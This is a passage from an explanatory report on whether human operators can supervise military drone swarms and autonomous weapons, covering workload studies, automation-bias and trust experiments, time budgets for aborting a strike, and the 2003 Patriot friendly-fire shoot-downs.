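The commander also did not have to recognise targets. DARPA had put up printed tags to represent civilians, hostile fighters and explosives, and the software looked up what each tag meant. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises but found it little use outdoors because the images were poor and bandwidth was limited. Adams and colleagues expect that less reliable recognition or more video could increase the workload. Their trial is good evidence that a trained person can assign tasks to about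 100 vehicles, but it did not test whether that person could judge what the vehicles found.

*Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) describes a system designed for one operator and up to 250 vehicles, but launching that many from a small area is itself a problem. At Fort Campbell, vehicles blocked one another's routes, and the commander sometimes had to "nudge" them apart. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET system, whose developers used the same exercise to test whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles.

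### Pilots with autonomous wingmen

A fighter pilot has less attention to spare than a commander in a quiet room. The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are semi-autonomous jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. The Belfer Center's *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* explains that they will add to the crewed fighters' strength without replacing the pilots. The Air Force ultimately wants 1,000 of them, according to Seck (2026), in *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development*, and has chosen designs from Anduril and General Atomics for production.

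The fan-out formula can account for the time the pilot spends flying. If flying takes up half the pilot's time, only half of each cycle remains for the wingmen, and the estimate of seven vehicles falls to 3.5, or three whole aircraft. In a dogfight the pilot could have almost no time left for the wingmen, which would then have to operate unsupervised when their decisions mattered most.

In January 2025 the Air Force's director of force design, Major General Joseph Kunkel, said that one fighter could control more drones than the service had thought, and with less sophisticated autonomy. He cited tests and simulations but said that the exact number was classified, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’*. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the pilots in those simulations were also fighting, or what they neglected in order to direct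 the drones.

Publicly described flights have involved far smaller groups. In February 2026 an F-22 flew with one drone standing in for the new aircraft, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon* reports. Aerospace America's *Air Force pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from concept to combat readiness* describes a more demanding test by a team at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, in which an F-15E and an F-16 worked with two autonomous XQ-58 drones in a simulated two-against-two fight beyond visual range. The main aim was to understand the pilot's workload and situational awareness (perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next). The test used one drone per crewed aircraft, and there may have been fewer drones than crew, since an F-15E normally carries two people.

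Exercises with the new aircraft have focused on how to use them. The U.S. Air Force's *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise* (2026) reports that airmen from an operational unit worked with Anduril's YFQ-44A at Edwards Air Force Base in California to develop tactics and procedures. AIN (2026) reports that the same unit later flew the aircraft alongside crewed fighters from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, in an exercise about operating from small, dispersed sites. Naval Aviation News' *F-35 Pilots, Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft Hone Tactics in Joint Simulation Environment* (2026) describes the Navy's work in a simulator on tactics for F-35 pilots and its own version of the drones. These exercises help integrate the drones but do not establish how many a pilot can direct.

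Pilots' preferences seem to change with practice. Speakers on a panel covered by Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* said that pilots first asked for as much information and detailed control as possible, then wanted less after repeated sessions, many of them virtual. Less data reduces mental effort, but pilots might also ask for less because they have come to trust the drones too much. The panel's account does not distinguish between these explanations.

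The pilot is only part of the staffing. Air Data News' *US Air Force tests how small teams will operate its new uncrewed* treats the number of people and the amount of equipment needed on the ground as the more important question at Creech. As at Fort Campbell, having each commander supervise many vehicles would not by itself mean that the force needs few people.

### One sentence for a whole fleet

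In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) launched a competition for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that would let one person command a mixed fleet by turning a spoken or typed order into instructions for each vehicle. In its announcement, the DIU calls for "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities", and for competitors to tackle harder parts in successive rounds. The prize money is $100 million, and the Navy is taking part, according to Defense Daily's *DIU, DAWG, Navy Launch $100 Million Challenge For Autonomous System Control*.

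Breaking Defense (2026) describes the hope that a service member without special training could command a whole group of vehicles. OFFSET is a reason for caution, because its commanders needed training even though their software already turned short orders into routes and assignments. Besides the controls, they had to learn how the software chose vehicles and routes so that they could recognise when it was choosing badly.

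Plain language makes an order quicker to give, but someone or something still has to fill in the details. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* describes a hypothetical naval watch officer who tells a group of vehicles to maintain surveillance, report contacts and start assessing the damage from an attack. Software would then have to decide which vehicle leaves its post, how close it goes and which sensor it uses. Checking those choices takes up some of the time saved, but if the officer does not check them, one misunderstood sentence could send the entire group to the wrong place.

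Some commands for whole teams are less open to interpretation. In a method also tried at an OFFSET exercise, a person marks areas of interest on a tablet, and the vehicles divide the search among themselves. Each vehicle keeps adjusting its path so that, over time, the group spends more effort on the marked areas. The operator does not have to assign individual routes. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) argues that the method should reduce the operator's mental load, but the developers had not yet tested that claim on people.

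Such commands eliminate some work. At Fort Campbell, automatic allocation saved the commander from choosing vehicles one by one, and the workload rose when it failed. Other work shifts to other times or people. The team wrote the mission plan before the shift, and crews handled the batteries during it. Problems with individual vehicles also remain. If each vehicle runs for an hour between problems that the software cannot solve, and each problem takes a person one minute, the formula gives a limit of 61 vehicles. Ordering 100 vehicles with one sentence does not raise that limit, because the person still has to solve each vehicle's problems separately.

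A heat map can make a swarm easier to take in by showing where it is without showing every drone. But Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that operators often still need to see individual machines to diagnose a fault. The researchers also consider it impractical to define one manageable swarm size for all tasks.

Their own experiments tested what happens when a swarm's size changes, as it would in combat when an opponent shoots drones down or another operator hands some over. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated swarms of 4 to 24 drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the participants had to name its colour. Accuracy was lower when the swarm had grown by eight drones since the previous clip than when its size had stayed the same. Changes of two or four drones had no clear effect on accuracy, but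 after a small decrease people often still reported a higher workload, as if the earlier effort had carried over. The participants were online volunteers with a very simple task, and software could report most missing drones. The result is still a reason to add vehicles a few at a time where the mission allows it.

In a more realistic display test, *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gave six professional pilots a headset showing a miniature three-dimensional city, in which up to 15 simulated drones inspected buildings. A pilot could take manual control of one drone while the others continued on their own or held their position. An early version automatically zoomed in on a selected drone and followed it. Pilots could take control faster this way, but they complained that they lost sight of the wider mission, so the designers made the zoom gentler. Pilots also asked for a flat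 map and a list of each drone's status alongside the model.

With this display, the pilots could supervise five to ten drones and keep their situational awareness. That is somewhat better than Kupriienko's estimate, but the task was a planned civilian inspection with no jamming and no targets to judge. Above ten drones, the pilots stopped trying to follow the whole fleet and mostly responded to alerts, so they relied on the software to detect problems.

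## Do operators trust the machine too much or too little?

An operator who mostly responds to alerts has to decide whether to believe each one. People sometimes follow advice they could have seen was wrong, and sometimes reject advice that was right. The error researchers find depends on whom they test, how busy those people are, what is at stake and how the experiment measures trust.

Automation bias is accepting a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. An operator with this bias can act on a bad recommendation (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's output even when it is better than one's own judgement.

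Trusting the machine too much or too little can kill people. Excessive reliance on automatic settings contributed to Patriot missile attacks on allied aircraft in 2003. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

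The aim is therefore calibrated trust, which means relying on the machine as much as its reliability in the situation warrants. An operator who simply trusts the machine more will accept more of its bad advice as well as more of its good advice.

### How a good recogniser can be wrong most of the time

Suppose that a drone's software finds 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of other objects, and that 2% of the objects it sees are military. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe a real system. Out of 10,000 objects, the software would sort them as follows:

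| | Military | Not military | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 190 | 490 | 680 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,310 | 9,320 |

Of the 680 alerts, 190 (about 28%) are correct, so an operator who accepts every alert is usually wrong. But 99.9% of the objects the software doesn't flag are not military vehicles. If h is the share of military vehicles the software finds, f the share of other objects it wrongly flags, and b the share of all objects that are military vehicles, then the share of alerts that are correct is hb / (hb + f(1 − b)).

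The same software's alerts would be correct 95% of the time over an armoured column where half the objects are military. An operator who learned to trust the alerts there would be making a serious mistake by trusting the same software as much over a town.

An operator who checks each alert can remove most of the false ones, but one who approves everything adds no protection. If the operator examines all 680 flagged images and judges 90% of them correctly, 171 real targets and 49 false ones remain, so 78% of the accepted alerts are right. This assumes that the operator's mistakes are unrelated to the software's, which is optimistic when both work from the same blurred image.

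One number cannot describe trust, because people can rate two machines similarly and still use them differently. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026), 68 people monitored simulated drones with a collision-warning aid. Some aids tended to miss dangers, and others tended to give false alarms. Both kinds of error lowered trust ratings by a similar amount. But people obeyed warnings more often when the aid was prone to misses, and they relied on its silence more when it was prone to false alarms. Both responses make sense, because a warning is more reliable from an aid that rarely gives false alarms, and silence is more reliable from one that rarely misses dangers.

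### Advice from an algorithm or an analyst

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still going through it.

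People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated rate rose from 20% for people with the least background in AI to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people with no knowledge of AI are wary of it, while a little knowledge makes people overconfident.

However, changing an answer is a mistake only if the new one is wrong, so the curve alone does not show who relied on the algorithm appropriately. The results for people who had done badly in the practice rounds are better evidence. Those who knew little about AI used the algorithm's advice correctly about 50% of the time, compared with nearly 70% for those who knew a lot. But few respondents were at the top of the knowledge scale: only 25 of 9,016 answered both quiz questions about AI fully correctly.

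People's confidence in their own ability also affected how often they changed their answers. Those who got every practice round wrong did so after more than 25% of the algorithm's recommendations, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score.

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer against a guide, the cadets were less than half as likely as the civilians to switch to a wrong answer from the algorithm. The cadets did so in 3.9% of all easier rounds with advice from an algorithm, including those in which the advice was right, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as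 practice scores, they estimated rates of 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the civilians.

The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's testing record. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when it had supposedly finished testing and 4.6% when it had not, while the civilians' rates were nearly the same (11.7% and 11.4%). The cadets' training may explain this, but the experiment cannot prove it, because the cadets volunteered for the test and took it three years later than the civilians.

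The paper's figures for algorithm aversion are less convincing. It reports that civilians rejected correct advice 45.1% of the time and cadets 44.4%, many times more often than they accepted wrong advice. But the cadet count seems to include many rounds in which the cadet was already right and the algorithm agreed, leaving nothing to reject. If 236 cadets each play five easier rounds and an algorithm advises them in four of the nine experimental conditions, there should be about 524 rounds with algorithmic advice. The paper counts 516, although advice that is right or wrong at random would contradict a cadet's first answer in only half of them. Kahn and colleagues note that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the algorithm.

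The researchers also chose at random whether the advice was right, so even the algorithm described as well tested was right only about half the time. The cadets had averaged 77% in practice and were often better off ignoring the advice, but they could not learn this because they received feedback only in the practice rounds. The two experiments show how much advice and labels sway people, but they are a poor test of whether people underuse a reliable system.

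### When the decision could kill civilians

A separate experiment, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), asked 2,015 Israeli military personnel to make targeting decisions, a task with higher stakes than identifying pictures of aircraft in a survey. Yahli Shereshevsky, a legal scholar at the University of Haifa, and his colleagues Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real decision-support system, software that recommends targets to a person. They compared strikes recommended by the system with strikes based on information from human intelligence officers. The abstract, which Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces, reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when expected civilian harm was high.

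*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants approved more strikes when the information came from people than when it came from AI. Giving participants more detail eliminated the difference. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but does not give the size of the difference and cautions that this is one study with clear limitations.

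The gap shows that the source of the information mattered, but not which group judged it correctly. Participants may have been too suspicious of the software or too ready to believe the officers. If most of a system's alerts are wrong, as in the example above, hesitating before a strike near civilians is calibrated trust. Calling the hesitation a bias requires knowing how often each source is right.

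American officers also trust a machine less when it can kill. In October 2023 Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed nearly 100 senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges and described the results for West Point's Modern War Institute. Each officer read nine randomly varied scenarios and rated their trust in an AI-enabled weapon or sensor from 1 to 5. They trusted the technology more when it was non-lethal, when people supervised it, when it made few false identifications and when its use complied with international law. Nearly 500 officer trainees at civilian universities took the survey the next month. They trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept false identifications if the system contributed a lot to the mission.

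One senior officer wrote that for strike systems with no human to hold accountable, "I want to see precision above 95% accuracy". The recogniser in the example is 95% accurate in the everyday sense, yet only 28% of its alerts are correct. An officer who asks for "95%" could therefore receive a system that meets the specification but is wrong about most of the targets it proposes. For 95% of its alerts to be correct when 2% of objects are military, the recogniser would have to wrongly flag only about one non-military object in a thousand, instead of one in twenty.

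Some people may not use the machine's information at all. The Australian Army Research Centre describes experiments in which researchers observed participants making decisions about lethal force in realistic simulations. The findings suggest that people do not always take an AI system's data into account. Persuading operators to trust the system more would not help if they overlooked its data rather than weighing and rejecting it.

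### What pilots say and what they do

Trust surveys are useful only if people's answers predict how they behave. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) tested this with 17 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. In four five-minute simulator trials, the aviators tracked a target, managed resources, monitored systems and handled communications at the same time. They could hand any task to automation that was either 70% or 90% reliable.

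The type of task predicted how much the aviators used the automation, but their general trust in technology and their ratings after each trial did not. They handed over resource management in 59 of 68 trials and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. When the software suggested taking over a task, they were more likely to agree when their workload was high.

The aviators used the 70% version as much as the 90% version, although it made about three times as many errors. This could be poor calibration, but someone doing four tasks at once may be better off with either version than with none. Performance improved by about one point for every additional 10% of the time they used the automation, but they did not report a lower workload, perhaps because they kept checking it. With only 17 people, the study could easily have missed a modest link between trust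 and use, but its results are still a reason not to treat a questionnaire as a measure of reliance.

Researchers therefore want to measure a pilot's trust during flight, so that a display could show more information when the pilot trusts the drones too much or too little. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, measured trust in 14 military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience. The training company CAE, which employs both researchers, funded the work. Participants directed four drones against air defences from an F-16 simulator. They rated their trust on a five-point scale on a tablet, which blinked if they had not entered a rating for 45 seconds. In some missions the software gave misleading advice about which of five radar emitters were real targets and which were decoys.

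Trust averaged 3.82 out of 5 in missions where all five recommendations, or only the first three, were good, and 2.37 in the others. Scielzo and Lin conclude that the first recommendations set the level of trust for the whole mission. But they averaged trust over whole missions, and when the quality of the advice changed, it did so only after the third recommendation, so part of this effect may come from the way they calculated it.

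Participants' live trust ratings did not correlate significantly with how well they identified targets. Their trust scores on a questionnaire after each mission did (r = 0.41), but this does not mean that trust improved performance, since good advice would have raised both.

The wrist sensor was even less useful. The simulator's metal shell blocked its signal and the experimenters made mistakes, so the only data it yielded from the pilots was heart rate. Heart rates differed slightly between the 30 seconds before participants learned whether they had identified a target correctly and the 30 seconds after. The difference was less than a tenth of the normal variation, and relief or surprise could explain it as well as trust could. Earlier work used pilots' gaze to estimate trust, with promising but preliminary results. For now, a display that adjusted itself to such signals might respond to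 a pilot's stress as if it were distrust.

When an operator supervises several drones, trust in one may also affect trust in the others. Earlier laboratory research suggested that one unreliable machine lowers people's trust in all the others, which psychologists call the pull-down effect. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes how Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues tested this with 13 experienced fighter pilots in a cockpit simulator. In each of six missions, the pilots watched four drones for errors and chose one to attack a ground target. Four of the missions included an unreliable drone.

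The faulty drone did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the other three, though it increased the pilots' workload. The pilots had been told to look for faulty drones, which may have helped them judge each drone separately. Lyons called for replication because the sample was small.

Whether a pilot should judge each drone separately depends on the fault. If one drone has a damaged camera, the pilot has no reason to doubt the rest. But if all four run the same recognition software and one mistakes a tractor for a tank, the others would probably make the same mistake in the same conditions. A pilot who still trusted them fully would be trusting them too much.

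### Why the results conflict, and what they say about combat

The experiments measured trust in different ways. Lushenko asked officers how they felt about imaginary systems, Horowitz and Kahn counted changed answers, and Ranes and colleagues recorded how long pilots left the automation on. Someone can say they distrust a machine and still use it because they are too busy to do the job themselves.

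The two experiments also made different comparisons. The Israeli experiment compared a machine with a human source, so approving fewer of the machine's strikes looked like aversion. The West Point experiment compared each cadet's answer with their own first answer, and switching to a wrong one counted as automation bias. The same person could show aversion in the first experiment and automation bias in the second.

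High stakes seem to make people more reluctant to follow a machine, while a heavy workload makes them more willing. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, people changed their answers about three percentage points more often. Those rounds combined less time with more obscured pictures, so the effect of time pressure alone is unknown. Combat involves both high stakes and little time, so an operator with 20 seconds to judge a possible target near a school has a strong reason to doubt the machine but very little time to act on that doubt.

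Expert pilots may know better than novices when a machine is wrong, but flying experience differs from experience with a particular algorithm. In the F-16 simulator, the pilots started out more inclined to trust technology in general than the novices did.

Reports from combat do not settle the question. Israel used a system called Lavender to identify people in Gaza as possible targets. A reader commenting on Schneier's post points out that *Black Box Warfare* mentions reports that operators approved Lavender's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders chose to accept. If so, the operators' psychology mattered less than their orders. An army can tell its soldiers to approve everything above a certain score,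 and the result will look like automation bias even if each of them has doubts.

Surveys can show which features of a system make officers wary, and simulators can show what pilots do when several tasks compete for their attention, but neither exposes people to months of exhaustion, fear and routine. Automation bias may develop slowly, as an operator sees hundreds of correct alerts and stops checking them, so a 12-minute survey or an afternoon in a simulator could easily miss it.

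### Remedies that can backfire

An obvious remedy is to have the machine explain its recommendations. In the Israeli experiments, additional detail removed the preference for human sources and, according to the abstract, led to more thoughtful evaluation. But an explanation that raises approval of good and bad strikes alike increases trust without helping people judge which recommendations deserve it. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that overly simple or demanding explanations can encourage misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. The measures that worked best made people engage critically with the output and check it independently.

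Another common proposal is to display how confident the software is, but this is dangerous when the scores are misleading. In Scielzo and Lin's experiment, a tablet gave each radar emitter a confidence score from 0 to 100%, and a score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack. Participants identified fewer targets correctly when the scores were misleading, even though they could check each drone's own sensor data.

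A confidence score that was accurate in testing can be wrong in a new area. In the example above, the software flags 95% of military vehicles and 5% of other objects. If engineers test it on equal numbers of each, 95% of its alerts are correct, and the display correctly shows 95%. But in an area where only 20 of 1,000 objects are military vehicles, it would flag 19 of them along with 49 other objects, so only 28% of its alerts would be correct. The display would still show 95% unless someone adjusted it for the new area. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, argues that analysts and commanders have to understand how a model arrived at its level of certainty and should corroborate an identification with other intelligence.

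Deliberate failures in training might keep operators alert by letting them see the machine fail before they depend on it. The nearest evidence is a 2016 review, cited by Kahn and colleagues, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A better machine can therefore make its operator worse at catching the mistakes that remain. None of the experiments described here compared soldiers trained with failures to soldiers trained without them.

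Such training could go wrong in several ways. Jackson and colleagues' results suggest that operators who see mostly false alarms will learn to ignore warnings, and that those who see mostly misses will stop trusting the system when it gives no warning. Too many failures of either kind could produce algorithm aversion, while too few may have no effect, since the Army aviators used the 70% and 90% versions equally. An exercise in which half the objects are military would also teach trainees to expect 95% of alerts to be correct, which is far too high for a patrol on which only 28% are.

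Operators could also record their own judgement before seeing the machine's. Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment did this, so each had an independent view to compare with the advice. In the field this takes time and reduces the number of drones one person can supervise, so a force that wants independent checks will need more operators or fewer drones.

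## Can a person still step in when something goes wrong?

Independent checks take time, and there is little of it once a vehicle is on its way to a target. To stop a mistaken attack, a person has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and get a command to the vehicle while it can still turn away. If any of these steps fails or takes too long, the person cannot stop the attack.

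### A time budget for stopping an attack

Suppose a drone requests a review when it is 1,000 metres from its target. At 20 metres per second, it will arrive in 50 seconds. The operator needs 12 seconds for each review, and the command takes another 2 seconds to reach the drone. These numbers are illustrative. If five drones, each 1,000 metres from its own target, send requests at the same moment, the operator has to deal with them one after another:

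| Request | Review ends | Command arrives | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 s | 14 s | 720 m |
| 2 | 24 s | 26 s | 480 m |
| 3 | 36 s | 38 s | 240 m |
| 4 | 48 s | 50 s | 0 m |
| 5 | 60 s | 62 s | None: the drone arrived 12 s earlier |

The fourth decision comes at 50 seconds, just as the drone arrives. This technically meets the deadline, but a real drone needs some distance to turn away. The fifth decision comes after the deadline.

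For distance d, speed v, review time r and command time c, at most (d/v − c)/r commands, rounded down, can arrive in time. Here that is (50 − 2)/12 = 4. At 40 metres per second only one command would arrive in time, while for a land vehicle moving at 5 metres per second 16 would. The formula assumes that the operator starts at once. If noticing the first alert takes five seconds, every command arrives five seconds later and the fourth also misses its deadline.

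A drone with a human in the loop doesn't attack until the operator approves, so a late decision may mean the force loses a target. With a human on the loop, the drone attacks unless the operator stops it in time. If the target is a civilian truck, the people in it may die because the operator decided too late.

### The hardest moments and the least practice

The 12-second figure is also based on the assumption that the operator is alert and well practised. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation tends to leave operators inattentive and out of practice. Her paper drew on studies of people who run industrial processes.

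Designers who consider operators unreliable try to remove them from the system. But designers also make mistakes, and they leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, according to a passage quoted in Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think* (2018). Those tasks may have little in common, and nobody may have thought about how to support the person doing them. They also tend to be the hard ones, such as working out why the automation has failed.

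An operator who takes over needs the skill to control the process by hand and the knowledge to diagnose the fault. Bainbridge cited research in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly with very few actions, while inexperienced ones overshot the level in both directions. These skills fade without use, so an operator whose automation has worked for months may be clumsy when it fails. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that switching from monitoring to controlling also takes time.

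This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and it applies more to some operators than to others. A Ukrainian pilot who uses terminal guidance still flies most of each sortie by hand. A supervisor of self-driving supply vehicles who takes the controls only when one is stuck under fire gets almost no practice at the hardest part of the job.

### Losing track while watching

Someone who steers a vehicle has to keep up with what it is doing, but someone who only monitors it can lose that awareness and then has to rebuild it before stepping in. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested whether touch signals could help.

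Eighteen students and researchers at Cranfield University in England watched a simulated land vehicle and a simulated drone travel by themselves for about ten seconds. Up to three other vehicles then approached at 15 metres per second, and the participants reported how many there were, where they were and the order they moved in. The participants had camera views, a vest that vibrated to show the direction of each approaching vehicle, or both. After every trial, they rated their situational awareness and workload.

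For the drone, the average awareness score rose from 16.0 with cameras alone to 21.5 with the vest, whether or not the screens were on. The land vehicle's average score was 21.3 with cameras, 23.7 with the vest and 25.5 with both. The paper's text gives 23.7 for both, but the component scores support 25.5. Workload did not differ significantly between the displays.

Participants reported less awareness and a higher workload when they monitored the drone than when they monitored the land vehicle. But the drone faced hazards from 14 positions at three heights, while the land vehicle faced them from eight positions on one level, so the result doesn't show that aircraft are always harder to monitor.

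The vest could be useful to an operator whose eyes are busy, but the scores measure how aware people felt. Earlier research that Wang and colleagues cite found that this type of rating follows confidence more closely than knowledge. Participants felt more aware with the vest and no screens than with cameras alone, although the vest gave them only directions. The simulator also had the location of every hazard, whereas a real vehicle has to detect a hazard before it can signal it. Participants had no deadline and never had to take over, so the experiment tested noticing and some understanding but not intervention.

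*The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators’ Performance* (2025) describes an experiment at Beijing Jiaotong University in which people had to take over when automation failed. Twenty students (19 in the analysis) used a joystick to keep a crosshair on a target while software handled alarms, radio settings and fuel pumps. In six-minute trials, the researchers made the automation fail at one, two or all three of these tasks, during one, two or three one-minute periods. Failures raised workload and reduced trust and performance, but some of these effects levelled off as the failures became more frequent or more severe.

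Those students were better prepared than Bainbridge's operators because they had just spent 30 to 45 minutes doing every task by hand, and the automation failed in nine of the ten trials. In a simulated lunar landing cited in the same paper, pilots became better at identifying failures as they met more of them. Operators of reliable automation see few failures, so they get little of this practice.

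### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

People supervising a weapon they have learned to trust can fail to prevent a mistaken attack, as happened in combat with the US Army's Patriot air-defence system. In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only after an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

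The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first case. On 22 March a Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's radar display marked it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an electronic identification request and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

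The inquiry found several causes:

- The computer's criteria for recognising such missiles were very broad, because they covered weapons from all over the world and not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado met them as it began its descent.
- The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault that the crew didn't know about, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
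- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it reached headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked a full picture of the airspace. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working alone, not that the software was.
- The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not concentrated on recognising false alarms.

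The crew noticed the alert and decided in time, but they didn't understand what they were looking at. According to the Ministry of Defence, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed if they had waited. But waiting would have been hard to justify with a missile apparently seconds away. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

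Accounts of the second case differ. On 2 April, a US Navy F/A-18 was returning from central Iraq to its aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's summary, in which one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery then also reported a missile. Each unit's report made the other units more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

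John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the Army Research Laboratory's work on the shoot-downs, gives a different account of the launch in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He writes that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look at each target, so they kept the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Radar interference then created a false ballistic missile track, and an officer gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer wanted only to prepare the launchers, but in automatic mode a launcher fired as soon as it was made ready. The missile's seeker searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found the F/A-18.

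Hawley's team read documents from the boards of inquiry, and his version explains more than the public summary, which doesn't say how the operators were fooled. The two versions may also describe the same order, because the instruction to ready the launchers had the effect of an order to fire. If Hawley is right, the safeguard meant to give people a second look failed because someone misunderstood or forgot what the machine would do next.

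Patriot did much better against its intended targets. The Defense Science Board (2005) judged its missile defence a substantial success, with eight of nine Iraqi ballistic missiles intercepted and the ninth a probable success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each missile, so even a very rare error was likely to kill someone. Two of the 11 US Patriot engagements were against friendly aircraft, roughly one for every 20,000 sorties.

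*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) traces the errors to decisions made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operator training did not include this information and consisted largely of what the investigators called "rote drills". According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some of the officers' skills for keeping track of the airspace had "atrophied". This resembles Bainbridge's argument, although the briefing attributed the decline to 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles, not to automation itself.

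Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, wanted to know how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers this an unrealistic demand. He recommends longer training that includes difficult cases, and he wants crews to expect the system to be wrong sometimes.

After the second shoot-down, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask, so the extra approval step in effect took Patriot out of the fight. No more missiles came, so the rule was never tested.

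### What carries over to unmanned vehicles

Patriot's problems apply most directly to drones that intercept other drones, because their crews have seconds to judge a track on a screen and friendly aircraft may be nearby. They also apply to any vehicle that operators seldom see fail, or that has a control mode where a harmless-looking command starts an attack. Drones that share recognition software also share its mistakes, so they could falsely confirm one another's readings, as the two batteries did.

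The Patriot crews, however, thought a missile was about to hit them or other troops, so holding fire seemed dangerous. An operator whose drone is approaching a parked truck can usually call off the attack and lose only an opportunity. On the other hand, the drone's operator depends on a long radio link and may lose it just when the drone needs a command, a problem the Patriot crews didn't have because they sat near their launchers. Civilians on a road also don't carry equipment that answers an identification request, as aircraft can.

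Experience with friendly aircraft hasn't stopped crews from misidentifying them. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* recounts how the US cruiser mistook an F/A-18 for an anti-ship missile in December 2024 and shot it down. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* reports that commanders saw the mistake coming too late to stop it.

### Accidents in naval trials

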